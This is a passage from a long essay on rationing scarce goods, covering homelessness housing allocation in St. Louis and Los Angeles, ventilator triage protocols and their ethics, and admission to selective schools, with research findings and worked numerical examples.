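The federal government has meanwhile loosened the national rule. Guidance from 2014 and 2016 had set the order in which federally funded supportive housing should take people, with special attention to the chronically homeless. HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled that guidance on 21 November, but did not withdraw HUD's separate 2017 requirements for coordinated entry. In San Diego, the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *New HUD Guidance* (2026) told local agencies they could now set priorities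 according to local needs, though existing projects had to honour their grant agreements.

A larger change concerns the kinds of housing there will be to allocate. In June 2026 HUD announced a $4.04 billion funding competition and declared that "housing first", the policy of offering people a home without first requiring treatment, had failed. The administration wants more *transitional housing*, which lasts up to two years and comes with services. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), HUD had funded no new transitional housing projects since the 2012 fiscal year. A federal judge ruled against the competition on 7 August. NACo's *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program* reports that an appeals court let it go ahead on 16 September while the appeal continued, with applications due at the end of that month.

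On 11 June HUD (2026) suspended LAHSA, accusing it of false statements and mismanagement. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that the suspension stopped the whole Los Angeles region from applying for that year's federal money. The court issued a preliminary injunction, which LAist reported would expire on 27 October. The county's own homelessness department had by then taken over the county-funded contracts, according to Los Angeles County's *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County-Funded Homeless Services Contracts* (2026).

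### Ranked by need, judged by returns

Agencies choose people by vulnerability, which can conflict with the standard HUD uses to evaluate local systems. HUD evaluates them largely by how many people return to homelessness services within two years, and future funding depends in part on reducing that number.

Suppose one place in transitional housing is free, and the person who doesn't get it will go to an emergency shelter. Gus has an 80% chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter stay and a 60% chance after transitional housing. Hal's chances are 20% and 15%. Gus gets the place under the need-first rule because his risk is higher, and under the gain-first rule because the place lowers his risk by 20 points and Hal's by only 5. But a manager who takes Gus will report a return rate of 60%, compared with 15% if she takes Hal. Because the return rate doesn't account for how likely people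 were to return without the programme, it gives her an incentive to choose those who would have done well anyway.

The count for the whole city works differently. It includes whoever went to the shelter, so the city can expect 0.8 returns if Gus gets the place and 0.95 if Hal does. A city-wide count therefore rewards gains. Neither measure gives any credit for serving the worst off as such, and if Gus's risk had fallen only from 80% to 78%, the city would have done better on paper by choosing Hal. (Researchers have put choices of this kind to members of the public and to language models.)

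Official counts also miss people the system turns away. In St. Louis, 3,987 households asked for help again within two years of leaving, but 1,921 of them had not received a place by the end of the period. A count based only on service use would include those 1,921 as successes, so fuller shelters would make the city's results look better.

### Reassigning households in St. Louis

The St. Louis figures come from *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023), which examines how many returns to the homelessness system a city could prevent by giving the same services to different people. It uses records of 13,940 households that entered the system from 2007 and left it by the end of 2012, linked to calls to a homelessness hotline. Each household had first received one of four services. Within two years, 43% of households came back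 after emergency shelter, 40% after rapid rehousing, 34% after transitional housing and 14% after homelessness prevention, which is one-off help for people about to lose their homes.

Those percentages can't show which service works best, because different people received each one. The researchers therefore trained a model on 35 facts about each household, such as income, disability and previous calls to the hotline, plus the service it received. The model adds together many small decision trees, each sorting households by a few of these facts. To estimate how a household would have done with a different service, the researchers changed only the entry for its service. The model would rate a household that returned as riskier than one that did not about 75% of the time.

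They then reassigned every household, week by week, for 166 weeks. For each week, they used a computer to look for the assignment with the smallest sum of p_ij, household i's estimated probability of returning after service j. Every household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than it had actually taken that week. This is one of Elster's placement problems, so an assignment is judged by its total.

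An earlier version of the study, Kube, Das and Fowler's *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, appeared at a conference in 2019 with quite different findings.

| | 2019 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the exercise | 5,095 | 10,043 |
| Households that really returned | 2,193 | 2,765 |
| Predicted returns, real assignment | 2,227 | 2,855 |
| Predicted returns, best assignment | 1,624 | 2,611 |
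| Predicted reduction | 603 (27%) | 244 (8.5%) |
| Households with a lower risk after reassignment | 1,690 | 3,522 |
| Households with a higher risk after reassignment | 1,662 | 2,133 |

(The 2023 paper gives its reduction as 5.57%, but that figure compares the predicted returns under the best assignment with the returns that really happened. Comparing one prediction with the other gives 8.5%.)

The 27% improvement found in 2019 shrank to less than a third of that in the later, fuller analysis, which covered more households but had fewer facts about each. After talking to their local partner, the researchers also added a rule that stopped the computer from offering prevention to people who had already lost their homes. The 2019 version could offer it to someone already sleeping in a car, which probably explains part of its larger gain.

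In the 2023 version, about a third of households moved to a service that suited them better, and a fifth to one that suited them worse. The households that gained were generally needier. Their average income was $872 a month, against $2,009 for those that lost out, they had called the hotline more often, and more of them were already homeless when they entered. In this case, pursuing the largest total gain also helped many of the people whom a need-first rule would favour. The households that lost out were more often families about to lose a home they owned or rented. Many of them were moved from prevention to shelter, which raised a household's predicted risk of returning by an average of 3 percentage points, while a move from shelter to prevention cut it by 12.

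The exchange looks good when measured by returns, but returns count only what happens after a household leaves the system. A family that gets help with its arrears keeps its home, while a family that goes to a shelter has already lost it, yet the two count as equal if neither asks for help again. For a family with children, losing the home is surely a greater harm than three points of extra risk.

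Kube and colleagues did try to protect households that would lose out. Ruling out any move that would raise a household's risk by more than 5 points increased predicted returns only from 2,611 to 2,644, so most of the improvement remained. About 17% of households still ended up with a somewhat higher risk than before. The safeguard's standard of fairness is the original assignment, which was largely first come, first served.

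Ranking by vulnerability did not cause the 244 returns, because St. Louis was not yet doing it. The study also left out permanent supportive housing, the service that vulnerability scores were mainly used to ration. Few households received it as their first service.

### What unrandomised records leave out

The model predicted 2,855 returns under the real assignment, close to the 2,765 observed. This comparison tests only its forecasts for the services households received. The reassignment depends on forecasts of how they would have fared with other services, and nobody can check those.

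Caseworkers chose who got which kind of housing help, often based on things the database did not record. A Los Angeles policymaker gave Johnston and colleagues the example of two men, one with a prosthetic leg and asthma, the other with schizophrenia and serious lung disease. They can look the same in the records, since each has a disability and a chronic illness, but a caseworker who meets them can tell that their situations differ. If she sends the first man to rapid rehousing and the second to transitional housing, and the first does better, the model will attribute the difference to rapid rehousing. It may then recommend rapid rehousing for the next man with schizophrenia.

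Random assignment would break this link between the service a client receives and the client's hidden traits. Researchers who match refugees to cities have been able to use past placements that were partly random. In St. Louis, the queue may have introduced some chance because the service a family received depended partly on what was available that week, but the researchers accept that they cannot rule out hidden differences between families.

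Optimising makes the problem worse because some of the estimated probabilities are too low by chance, and an algorithm that minimises their total will tend to select those. The predicted improvement is therefore likely to be too large, even if the errors average out to zero across all households and services. A trial that used the new assignment in some weeks and the old one in others would give a much better estimate of the true improvement.

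### Reasons to exaggerate

Several of the Los Angeles policymakers thought that VI-SPDAT scores were inflated. Clients may know that a higher score leads to housing, and case managers want their clients housed, so the answers get "fluffed up", as one of them put it. Officials withhold some details of the process partly to prevent this. Inflation is unfair to honest clients and to those whose case managers are more scrupulous or less experienced.

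One remedy is to check some of the answers afterwards. In work that Das summarises, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik showed that such audits can give people a reason to tell the truth, and found that scarcity makes the problem fundamentally different. An agency may have to audit many people. Suppose that an applicant has a 10% chance of a flat if she is honest and a 50% chance if she exaggerates, and that the only penalty for being caught is losing the flat. Exaggerating no longer helps her if the agency audits at least 80% of the people it houses, because her chance of getting and keeping the flat is then 10% or less. If the agency adds a penalty as bad for her as the flat is good, auditing 40% is enough. But it is hard to think of a penalty that severe that would be decent to impose on someone living in a car.

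Scarcity adds a further difficulty because each applicant's position depends on what everyone else reports. If the others exaggerate, the honest applicant's 10% shrinks, and she has to exaggerate too just to keep her place. Audits also work only for answers that can be checked against a record. A hospital can confirm a stay, but usually nobody can confirm how often someone has been attacked on the street.

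### What Los Angeles policymakers wanted from AI

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape LAHSA's matching policies and showed them a system that Tang and colleagues had designed. The system assigns each client to one of three queues, for services only, rapid rehousing or permanent supportive housing, to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness for good. In simulations, it produced about 300 more successful exits than the historical policy, a gain of 2%.

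Beforehand, ten of the 13 had mixed feelings about using AI for matching. Afterwards, five were positive, seven were mixed and one remained opposed, arguing that a computer would remove human connection from the work. The others hoped it would spare exhausted caseworkers some tedious work and reduce human bias, and nearly all wanted a person to stay involved. This is fairly weak evidence that the tool is a good idea. The researchers recruited the group through a contact at LAHSA, an AI expert interviewed them, and the conversation focused on what the system might achieve rather than on the causal assumptions behind the 300 exits.

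The policymakers were more informative about what the designers had missed. They disagreed about whether racial groups should receive supportive housing at equal rates or leave homelessness at equal rates. Jo, Tang and colleagues had shown that a single policy is very unlikely to do both, and the choice matters in Los Angeles, where Black clients get supportive housing at least as often as others but return to homelessness much more often. Some policymakers also doubted that clients should know their place in the queue, because a person who learns that the wait is ten years may give up on the agency. One said that when a politician telephones about a particular client, the staff house that client, whatever the score.

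They complained most often about the data, which they called "horrible" and "really crappy". Staff forget to update files, and some agencies take record-keeping less seriously than others, so those agencies' clients could lose out if a computer did the ranking. One policymaker said that when somebody moves in, the agency ticks a box to mark them as housed but records little about whether the placement was good.

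## The case for serving those who will gain most

Homelessness agencies put the people at greatest risk first, but most hospitals that plan for a ventilator shortage do not. Their plans usually give ventilators to patients who are neither the closest to death nor able to recover without one. The case for this gain-first rule is clearest in an emergency.

### More survivors from the same machines

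Suppose that 100 patients reach a hospital with 40 free ventilators, and that doctors can sort them into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Survive without a ventilator | Survive with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 40 | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Severely ill but treatable | 40 | 5% | 70% | 65 points |
| Dying | 20 | 1% | 10% | 9 points |

With no ventilators at all, about 40 of the 100 would live. How many more survive depends on who gets the machines.

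| Rule | Who gets the 40 ventilators | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-first | the 40 treatable patients | 66 |
| Lottery | 40 drawn at random from the treatable and the dying | 59 |
| Need-first | the 20 dying patients and 20 of the treatable | 55 |
| Outcome-first | the 40 mildly ill patients | 41 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the middle group comes first. A ventilator makes little difference to a patient who would survive without it or die even with it.

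The main argument for gain-first is that it saves eleven more people here than need-first. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) suggests that saving the most lives needs no special justification, since each life is valuable. People who are not utilitarians can accept this principle too. The University of Pittsburgh's model hospital policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), justifies it on the grounds that everyone has a claim on society to be protected from premature death, and that if society cannot meet all of these claims, it should meet as many as it can.

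Utilitarians extend the argument from lives to welfare of every kind. If a good would give Ana 10 points of welfare and Ben 35, giving it to Ana makes total welfare 25 points lower than giving it to Ben. The standard reply is that no one experiences the total. Ana has only her own life to live, and Ben's gain does not compensate her for going without the good, so anyone who defends giving it to whoever gains most needs to show why she should accept that rule.

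### Choosing without knowing who you are

The veil of ignorance is meant to do this. If everyone has an equal chance of ending up in each position, as Harsanyi assumes, the expected result of a rule is the total divided by the number of people. For Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, that is 43.75 points if the good goes to Ben and 37.5 if it goes to Ana. Someone who cared only about the expected result would choose gain-first. A more cautious person might give up 6.25 points on average to improve the worst positions, so for housing or income the argument depends on how people feel about risk.

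In the ventilator example, caution makes no difference if the only possible outcomes are living and dying. The chooser has a 66% chance of living under gain-first and 55% under need-first, and a cautious person would want the higher chance as much as a gambler would. Rawls's advice to judge options by their worst outcome doesn't favor need-first either, because the worst outcome is death under both rules. The argument for gain-first weakens again once the chooser considers how long people live, since a cautious person might well care more about reaching 40 than about getting from 80 to 90.

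A harder problem is that real patients are not behind a veil of ignorance. A woman with severe lung disease knows that she would probably be in a low-priority group, so her own chance is not 66%. The reply that she would have agreed to the rule before she fell ill fails if she was born with the disease. In that case the veil can describe an impartial way to choose, but it can't provide her consent.

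### Stewardship

Doctors allocate ventilators that they do not own and that other people make sacrifices to keep running. In March 2020, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues argued in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* that it is hard to justify asking health workers and the public to take risks if the promise that this will save lives is illusory. A nurse who risks infection to look after a ventilated patient has a reason to care whether the patient could benefit, and a family that donates a relative's organs has a reason to care whether the recipient could.

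This is a good argument against waste, but it does not fully justify gain-first. A hospital wastes nothing by treating a patient whose chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points instead of one whose chance would have risen by 65. The people whom gain-first would turn away are also members of the public who helped pay for the ventilators.

### A ventilator protocol, step by step

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) set out a full protocol for an influenza pandemic. The patient's own doctor examines the patient and passes the results to a triage officer or committee, which never meets the patient and decides who gets a ventilator.

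The doctor first excludes patients with a condition that would kill them almost at once even with aggressive treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to resuscitation. These patients receive palliative care, though they can have a ventilator if one is spare.

The next step is a survival score called SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points for the state of each of six systems: the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, blood pressure, the brain and the kidneys. The worst possible total is 24. The triage officer turns the score into a colour.

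| Colour | First assessment | Access to a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 or below, or a single failing organ | first |
| Yellow | 8 to 11 | if any remain after the red group |
| Blue | 12 or above, or an excluded condition | none while ventilators are scarce |
| Green | no significant organ failure | not needed |

If there are more red patients than ventilators, the hospital holds a lottery. The only exception is that a child may go ahead of an adult with an equal chance of survival.

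In the last step, the hospital reassesses patients after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. For example, a man who scores 9 on arrival might get a ventilator because no red patient is waiting. If he still scores 9 after two days, he becomes blue, and the hospital can give his ventilator to a new red patient. If his score has fallen to 6, he becomes red and keeps it, even if other red patients are waiting. When several blue patients are on ventilators, the hospital uses another lottery to choose which of them loses one.

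SOFA estimates how likely a patient is to die, which is closer to a final level than to a gain. It still works roughly as a ranking by gain, because nearly everyone who needs a ventilator would die without it and so has about the same baseline. The green category takes out the people whose baseline is high. (One sentence in the guidelines' summary has the logic backwards: it gives the lowest access to patients likely to die without treatment and to those least likely to die with it. The colour codes leave no doubt about what the Task Force meant.)

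The same reasoning implies that patients should be reassessed during treatment. For a patient already on a ventilator, the benefit of continuing is measured against what would happen if staff removed it now, regardless of how many days the patient has already spent on it. Emanuel and his colleagues accept this, although they expect that withdrawing ventilators will be extremely traumatic for clinicians, some of whom might refuse to do it.

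Ranking patients by how much each would gain can still fall short of saving the most lives, because patients need ventilators for different lengths of time. A ventilator that one patient needs for 14 days could instead treat two patients who need it for a week each. New York's protocol deals with this only indirectly, by taking ventilators away from patients who fail to improve. Han and Koch (2020), who both worked on the guidelines, point out in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that Covid patients typically needed 10 to 14 days of ventilation. They advise against applying the 48- and 120-hour checks strictly to these patients.

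When Han and Koch wrote, no American state or hospital had officially had to use SOFA to allocate ventilators, so nobody knew how well it would work. Simulation is the obvious substitute for real use. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a model from the records of 2,365 ventilated patients in New York City in spring 2020. They used it to test eight strategies, including New York's rules, a lottery and first come, first served, but left the results for a separate paper.

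### From principles to pandemic rules

Much of the pandemic guidance draws on the 2009 analysis by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel. They examine eight simple principles:

- lottery
- first come, first served
- sickest first
- youngest first
- saving the most lives
- saving the most life-years
- favouring people who will be useful to others
- rewarding people who have been useful already

They call a principle insufficient if it ignores something that matters, and flawed if it counts something that does not. They consider saving the most life-years insufficient but not flawed, so it can be part of a larger system. They reject sickest-first allocation as flawed. They argue that if livers are always scarce, it is arbitrary to favour a patient who is acutely ill today over one whose liver disease is progressing and who will be just as ill later.

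That is a strong objection to ranking people by their present condition. It is weaker against a need-first rule based on baseline levels, because the second patient's baseline may be just as low. They also count need in another form. Their proposal, the *complete lives system*, gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40, on the grounds that those who die young are the worst off over a whole life. It combines this with prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries, and in public health emergencies it also favours people whose work saves others.

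The 2020 guidance by Emanuel and his colleagues is closer to pure gain-first. It makes maximising benefits the most important value in a pandemic, and uses sickest-first only where that maximises benefits. Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, objects that the guidance's four values (maximising benefits, equality, usefulness to others and priority for the worst off) are inconsistent. They can conflict, but ranking them resolves the conflict. The drawback is that need then has almost no influence on allocation.

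Benefit can be measured in lives saved or in years of life gained, and the two measures can favour different patients. In 2009, Persad and colleagues asked whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 years each. Saving the three saves more lives but gains only 30 years of life, half as many as saving the 20-year-old. They left the question open. The pandemic guidance gives priority to survival with a reasonable life expectancy, and considers length of life only when comparing patients with similar chances of survival.

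The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) was designed to save both lives and life-years. It assigned points to patients and gave priority to those with the lowest totals. The 2021 version dropped saving life-years as a goal.

| | April 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 1 to 4 points | 1 to 4 points |
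| Likely to die within a year even if treatment works | 4 more points | 4 more points |
| Likely to die within five years | 2 more points | no points |
| Front-line essential worker | some priority, details left open | 1 point off |
| Lives in a very disadvantaged area | no adjustment | 1 point off |

Suppose that Ivy has a 30% risk of dying in hospital and a heart condition that will kill her in about three years. Jon has a 60% risk of dying in hospital but would live another 30 years if he survived. Suppose also that these risks give Ivy 2 points and Jon 3. Under the 2020 policy, Ivy's total is 4, so Jon comes first with the lower score. Under the 2021 policy, her total is 2, so she comes first. The 2020 policy would save more years on average (12 for Jon against 2 for Ivy), while the 2021 policy ranks patients by their chance of leaving hospital alive.

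Between the two versions, disability organisations were challenging state triage plans before the Office for Civil Rights at the federal Department of Health and Human Services. They believed Tennessee's plan would deny ventilators to people with conditions such as advanced neuromuscular disease and dementia, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR resolves complaint with Tennessee following revision to crisis standards of care* (2020). The Arc, a disability-rights organisation, reported that the complaint against Utah also challenged the less obvious practice of keeping disabled people eligible but ranking them lower.

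Both states revised their plans. Utah's case was the seventh that the HHS Office for Civil Rights resolved over discrimination concerns during the pandemic, according to its *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). In the tenth, Arizona agreed to stop letting doctors put younger and non-disabled patients first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021). New York had already narrowed its rules in 2015. Han and Koch explain that the revision defined survival as getting through the immediate illness, and so removed kidney dialysis from the list of exclusions.

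### Losing twice

The philosopher John Harris called this problem *double jeopardy*. Someone who has the bad luck to be disabled or chronically ill gains less from treatment as a result, and is then given lower priority for it. How widely this objection applies depends on which kind of gain an institution counts.

Four hypothetical patients will all die without a ventilator. Kay has no other condition, Lea uses a wheelchair, Max has a disease that will shorten his life, and Nora has damaged lungs that make the ventilator less likely to save her. A *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY) multiplies each year of life by a rating of its quality. Persad and colleagues report that a measure used by Britain's National Health Service rated moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of perfect health.

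| Patient | Chance of survival with a ventilator | Years if she or he survives | Expected life-years | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay | 60% | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Lea | 60% | 30 | 18 | 15.3 |
| Max | 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Nora | 40% | 30 | 12 | 12 |

The objection is strongest when a ventilator would save Lea and Kay equally well, because Lea then loses only if quality of life is counted. Persad and colleagues reply that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anybody else, so the quality rating may be wrong. I doubt that better ratings would be enough, because even if Lea's life were slightly less good than Kay's, that would be a poor reason to let her die. QALYs count against disabled people like Lea when a treatment saves their lives but leaves the disability in place, whereas a treatment that restored her mobility would earn extra credit for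 doing so.

The pandemic guidance leaves out quality of life, but whether it should count is still an open question. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) respond to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who defend both quality-of-life judgements and sickest-first allocation.

Max is at a disadvantage only when years count. Ignoring his prognosis protects him, but it also means treating a patient who will live three years exactly like one who will live thirty. The Pittsburgh policy explicitly accepts this to avoid penalising people with life-shortening disabilities or those whose poverty has shortened their lives. But it keeps one sharp cutoff for life expectancy, which can produce strange results. A patient with a 10% risk of dying in hospital and eleven months to live afterwards has 5 points. Another, with an 80% risk and two years to live, has 4 points and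 comes first. Yet the first patient is far more likely to leave hospital alive and could expect about ten more months of life on average, compared with about five for the second.

Nora's case is the hardest, because ignoring her lower chance of survival would cost lives. A defender of gain-first can say that her life counts exactly as much as Kay's, and that the same rule would apply to anyone else with a 40% chance. Both points are true, but Nora still bears the illness and is then passed over because of it. Giving extra weight to the worse off does not obviously help her either, since she and Kay both face death and so have the same baseline. To favor her, the extra weight would have to reflect the illness she has lived with until now.

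Pittsburgh's deductions work somewhat like this, and a single point can make a large difference. A bus driver who has a 70% risk of death and lives in a very disadvantaged area starts with a score of 3, then loses 1 point for the job and 1 for the address. The resulting score of 1 ties with that of an office worker from a richer area whose risk is 10%, and if the driver is much younger, the driver gets the ventilator. A hospital might defend this as fair, but it would no longer be trying to save the most lives.

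Some of the disadvantage comes from mismeasurement, which benefits nobody. SOFA's brain score uses a coma scale that includes points for speech. A fully awake man who follows instructions but has never been able to speak scores 11 out of 15, which adds 2 points to his SOFA total. An illness that would give a speaking patient a total of 7 gives him 9, which drops him from red to yellow. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, a study of 95,549 intensive-care patients, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that Black patients died less often than white patients with equivalent scores. A hospital that relied on the score would therefore also underestimate how much Black patients stood to gain.

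Cruder proxies are worse. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* describes a 2020 draft from Ontario that excluded people with severe cognitive impairment and people who could not manage the activities of daily living, on the grounds of likelihood of survival. Needing help to get dressed is at best indirect evidence of how someone would do on a ventilator.

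### A fair chance

When a scarce good goes to whoever will gain most, even a slight difference in expected gain decides who gets everything. If a ventilator would raise one patient's chance of survival by 51 percentage points and another's by 49, the first patient gets it and the second gets nothing, although they have almost equally good claims to it.

The philosopher John Taurek took this concern furthest. He argued that when we can save either five strangers or one, we should toss a coin, giving everyone a 50% chance, because no person stands to lose more than one life. Broome also thinks the coin is fair, but he would save the five. The veil explains why many people agree with him. Somebody who might be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of living if the rule is to save the five, but only a one-in-two chance with a coin toss.

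Between tossing a coin and always choosing the larger gain there is a weighted lottery. Dan Brock proposed giving patients chances in proportion to their expected benefit, and Frances Kamm discussed a similar procedure for groups of different sizes, in which the five would have five chances in six. For two patients and one ventilator, it works out like this:

| Gains in survival | Lives saved per 100 choices, larger gain always served | Weighted lottery | Coin toss |
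|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 points | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 and 40 points | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 points | 90 | 82 | 50 |

If two patients' chances of survival would rise by g1 and g2, with g1 the larger, the weighted lottery saves on average g2(g1 − g2)/(g1 + g2) fewer lives per choice than always treating the patient who would gain more. The difference is close to zero when the gains are nearly equal, which is also when the second patient has the strongest complaint about getting nothing. With gains of 60 and 40 percentage points, the lottery saves on average 8 fewer lives in every 100 choices, which seems like a lot of lives to lose for fairness.

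Persad and colleagues think it is plainly wrong to choose at random between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. In *Allocating Medicine Fairly in an Unfair Pandemic* (2021), Persad adds that random allocation permits unnecessary deaths and concentrates them among the people most exposed to infection. A lottery gives each patient who reaches the hospital the same chance, so a neighbourhood that sends twice as many patients will suffer twice as many deaths from the shortage. This is a fair criticism of lotteries as a remedy for inequality, though ranking patients by survival does not remove the difference in exposure either.

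When patients' chances of survival are close, though, nobody can predict survival precisely enough to separate them. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, researchers applied two sets of rules to past intensive-care admissions. One set gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of them and the other to 8.9%, and these were substantially different patients.

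New York treats everyone within a colour as equal and draws lots among them, reasoning that a score of 5 does not show a lower risk than a score of 6. That is sensible, but the same problem remains at the boundary between colours, where a patient with several failing organs and a score of 8 gets no ventilator until every patient with a 7 has one. A weighted lottery would avoid this sudden drop in priority, but it would be harder to run in a crisis and to explain to families.

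### Many small benefits

Any rule that adds up gains can let many small gains outweigh a life. Persad and colleagues compare treating appendicitis, which gives a few people many QALYs, with capping teeth, which gives a small benefit to many people. If saving a life is worth 40 QALYs and capping a tooth is worth 0.01, then capping 4,001 teeth counts for more than saving the life. Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the number of teeth required, but enough capped teeth would still outweigh the life.

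One response is to accept the conclusion. Health systems pay for dentistry with money that could have prolonged somebody's life, and people run a small risk of death for convenience whenever they drive to the shops. Someone choosing in advance might well accept a 1-in-4,000 risk of death for lasting relief from a bad tooth.

Kamm responds by limiting which benefits can be added up. If a doctor can save either of two strangers, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not decide who lives. On this view, only benefits that are large enough compared with a life can be weighed against it. But the limit is hard to set. If enough lost legs could outweigh a death, and enough lost toes could outweigh a lost leg, it is unclear why enough lost toes could not outweigh a death.

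In triage this problem seldom arises in its extreme form, because everyone competing for a ventilator stands to lose their life. But it can still arise, depending on how survival is defined. Suppose the same ventilators could get either ten patients out of hospital who would each die of something else three weeks later, or one patient who would live another 20 years. Under New York's measure, this is a choice between saving ten lives and saving one. Persad and colleagues suggest that a few weeks of life may be too small a benefit to set against a large one. Pittsburgh's one-year line, despite its odd results, would put the single patient first.

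## Selective schools: choosing those expected to finish highest

Selective schools rank children by tests and past grades, which predict later attainment fairly well, and fill their places from the top of the list. This is the outcome-first rule in practice. It favours applicants who would do well almost anywhere and takes no account of how much the school would add to what a child achieves. Doctors who ration ventilators, by contrast, pass over patients who would recover without one.

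### Filling places from the top

New York's traditional exam schools rank applicants by a single test. The top scorer gets their first choice, and each applicant down the list gets their favourite among the schools with places left. In the years economists have studied most closely, Boston combined grades in maths and English with a four-part entrance exam.

Chicago modifies the rule by also considering where applicants live. In 2015–16, 13,400 pupils applied for 3,600 places at the city's 11 selective high schools (Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre, *Selective enrollment high schools in Chicago*, 2018). Each school gave 30% of its places to the highest scorers in the city. It divided the rest equally among four tiers of neighbourhoods, from the poorest to the richest, and took the highest scorers within each. Without the tiers, children from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would have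 received about 8% of the offers at the most competitive schools, instead of 18%.

The usual justification for such schools is closer to gain-first. *The Role of Selective High Schools in Equalizing Educational Outcomes* (Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre, 2017) describes them as an option for strong students who might benefit from a harder curriculum than ordinary schools offer. A high entrance score is decent evidence that a child can follow that curriculum, but much weaker evidence of how well the child would do without it.

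### Applicants just above and just below the cutoff

Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least 80 on its entrance test. Its pupils go on to average 85 in their final exams, and the applicants it rejected average 55. Most of that 30-point gap probably existed before the pupils enrolled, so it is a very poor estimate of how much they gained from attending the school.

Economists look at the cutoff instead. A child who scores 79 and a child who scores 80 may differ by one lucky guess, but only the second gets an offer. Say that the 79s later average 68 in their final exams and the 80s average 70. Elsewhere on the scale, each extra mark on the entrance test goes with half a mark more in the finals, so the 80s would have averaged about 68.5 without an offer. The offer therefore added 1.5 points. If three-quarters of the children with offers accept them, and nobody below the cutoff gets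 in, attending the school added

1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 points

for the children who took up their offers. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*.

That 2-point gain applies to children who scored about 80. The comparison cannot show how much a girl who scored 99 gained, because the school rejected no one with a similar score. It also cannot show how much a boy who scored 50 would gain, though a school that selected for gain might want to admit him. Random assignment, as in Tennessee's class-size trial, could measure gains across the whole range of scores, but a school that admits by rank does not assign places at random.

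### Exam schools in Boston and New York

*The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2012) made the cutoff comparison at three exam schools in Boston and three in New York. Children who got in had much higher-scoring classmates. Successful applicants to Brooklyn Tech typically moved from schools near the 30th percentile in New York State for average scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, to one at about the 99th. At each Boston cutoff, classmates' average score on earlier maths tests jumped by about half a standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of pupils to the 69th.

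Admission offers barely changed applicants' own results. In New York, an offer changed scores on the state's English exams by about 0.01 of a standard deviation, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out even modest gains. In Boston, the combined effect on state test scores was close to zero. Offers there did not raise SAT scores, and there was little sign that they affected whether or where applicants went to college. The main exception was tenth-grade English in Boston, where Black and Hispanic applicants gained 0.17 of a standard deviation, enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

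Some of these comparisons are between two exam schools. Of the seventh-grade applicants whose enrolment at Boston Latin School depended on an offer, about nine in ten would otherwise have gone to Boston Latin Academy, the next most selective. Only the comparison at the cutoff for the O'Bryant school, the least selective of the three, is directly between an exam school and ordinary schools. At all three Boston cutoffs, few of the effects on test scores differed clearly from zero.

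The researchers also partly addressed the problem of marginal students. Any single test is a noisy measure, so some very able children score near the cutoff on a bad day. Applicants near the cutoff who had been in the top quarter on earlier state tests were, on average, well ahead of the typical exam-school pupil, but they gained no more than the other applicants near the cutoff. A lottery avoids the cutoff problem altogether. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cite a study of selective middle schools in China that admitted some pupils by lottery, which also found no gain in achievement.

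The schools may still be useful. Pupils at Boston Latin School almost certainly learn more Latin, as the researchers point out, and exam schools may have clubs and activities whose benefits do not appear in test scores. The study also did not follow pupils into work. But most of the children these schools chose would probably have done well in exams without them.

### Chicago and the next-best school

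Selective schools in Chicago did not raise test scores either, according to Barrow and colleagues, though their pupils felt safer and got on better with their classmates. Among pupils from the poorest neighbourhoods, admission lowered the average eleventh-grade GPA from about 2.8 to 2.5 and reduced the likelihood of attending a selective college by 16 percentage points.

Barrow and colleagues think the reason may be class rank. The tiers set lower cutoffs for children from poorer neighbourhoods, so those admitted tended to start near the bottom of the class. Poor children who lived in rich neighbourhoods had to meet a higher cutoff, and admission did not harm them in this way. If colleges look at grades without allowing for how strong a student's classmates were, a student could have a worse application without having learned any less.

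Angrist, Pathak and Zárate (2019), in *Choice and Consequence*, found a less favourable result for maths and explained it differently. Among applicants with below-median prior scores, each year at a Chicago exam school lowered maths scores by about 0.1 standard deviations on a tenth-grade test and 0.06 on an eleventh-grade test. The effects were similar at more and less selective schools, and for applicants from richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This pattern would be unexpected if the work were simply too hard for children the tiers had helped.

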